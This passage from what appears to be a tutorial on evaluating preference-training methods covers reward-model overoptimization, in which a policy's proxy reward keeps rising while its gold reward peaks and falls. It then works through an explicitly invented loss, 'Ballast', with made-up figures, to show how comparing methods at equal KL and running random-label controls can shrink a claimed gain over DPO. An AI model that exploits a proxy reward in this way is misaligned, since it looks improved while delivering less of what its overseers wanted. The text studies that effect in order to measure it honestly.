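Comparing several such curves can also help locate the error. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The peak therefore seems to depend more on the reward model than on the size of the policy. If the peak had moved a lot with policy size, the policy's own training would have been a more likely cause.

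### An invented example

Suppose a team proposes a preference loss called Ballast. The loss and all the numbers below are invented. The team says Ballast improves on DPO by giving less weight to labels that are probably wrong. After 1,000 steps (one epoch), Ballast has a win rate of 56% against a fixed set of answers, compared with 50% for DPO and 40% for the starting model. Each figure has a standard error of 0.3 points.

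| Steps | DPO loss | DPO KL (nats) | DPO win rate | Ballast loss | Ballast KL (nats) | Ballast win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.61 | 18 | 54.5% | 0.63 | 7 | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 40 | 50.0% | 0.55 | 18 | 56.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.21 | 95 | 41.0% | 0.30 | 44 | 47.0% |

The rows also serve as the plot of objective against target. With longer training, each method's win rate peaks long before its loss stops falling, then declines. So nearly minimizing the loss doesn't explain why either method does well.

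Ballast moves the policy about a quarter as fast as DPO. When both are compared at 18 nats, Ballast's lead is 1.5 points instead of 6, so 4.5 points of the original lead came from comparing Ballast near its peak with DPO well past its own. Running DPO at a quarter of its learning rate for 1,000 steps gives 54.4%, which confirms this.

Next, the team adds a KL penalty to DPO and trains for 4,000 steps. The win rate levels off at 54.3%, about the same as with early stopping, so an explicit penalty can replace early stopping for DPO. The penalty doesn't account for the remaining difference from Ballast.

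After 1,000 steps on coin-flip labels, DPO is still at 40.1%, but Ballast has risen to 41.0%. Ballast may be changing something the judge prefers, such as answer length, regardless of the labels. If this effect is the same with real labels, it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 points. The remaining 0.6 points have a standard error of about 0.6, so they could easily be chance.

Ballast might still be worth using, since a slower loss is easier to stop at the right time. But the results give little support to the claim that it discounts wrong labels. The team could test this directly by reversing, say, 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels and comparing the two losses at the same KL each time. If the claim is right, Ballast's lead should grow as more labels are reversed.
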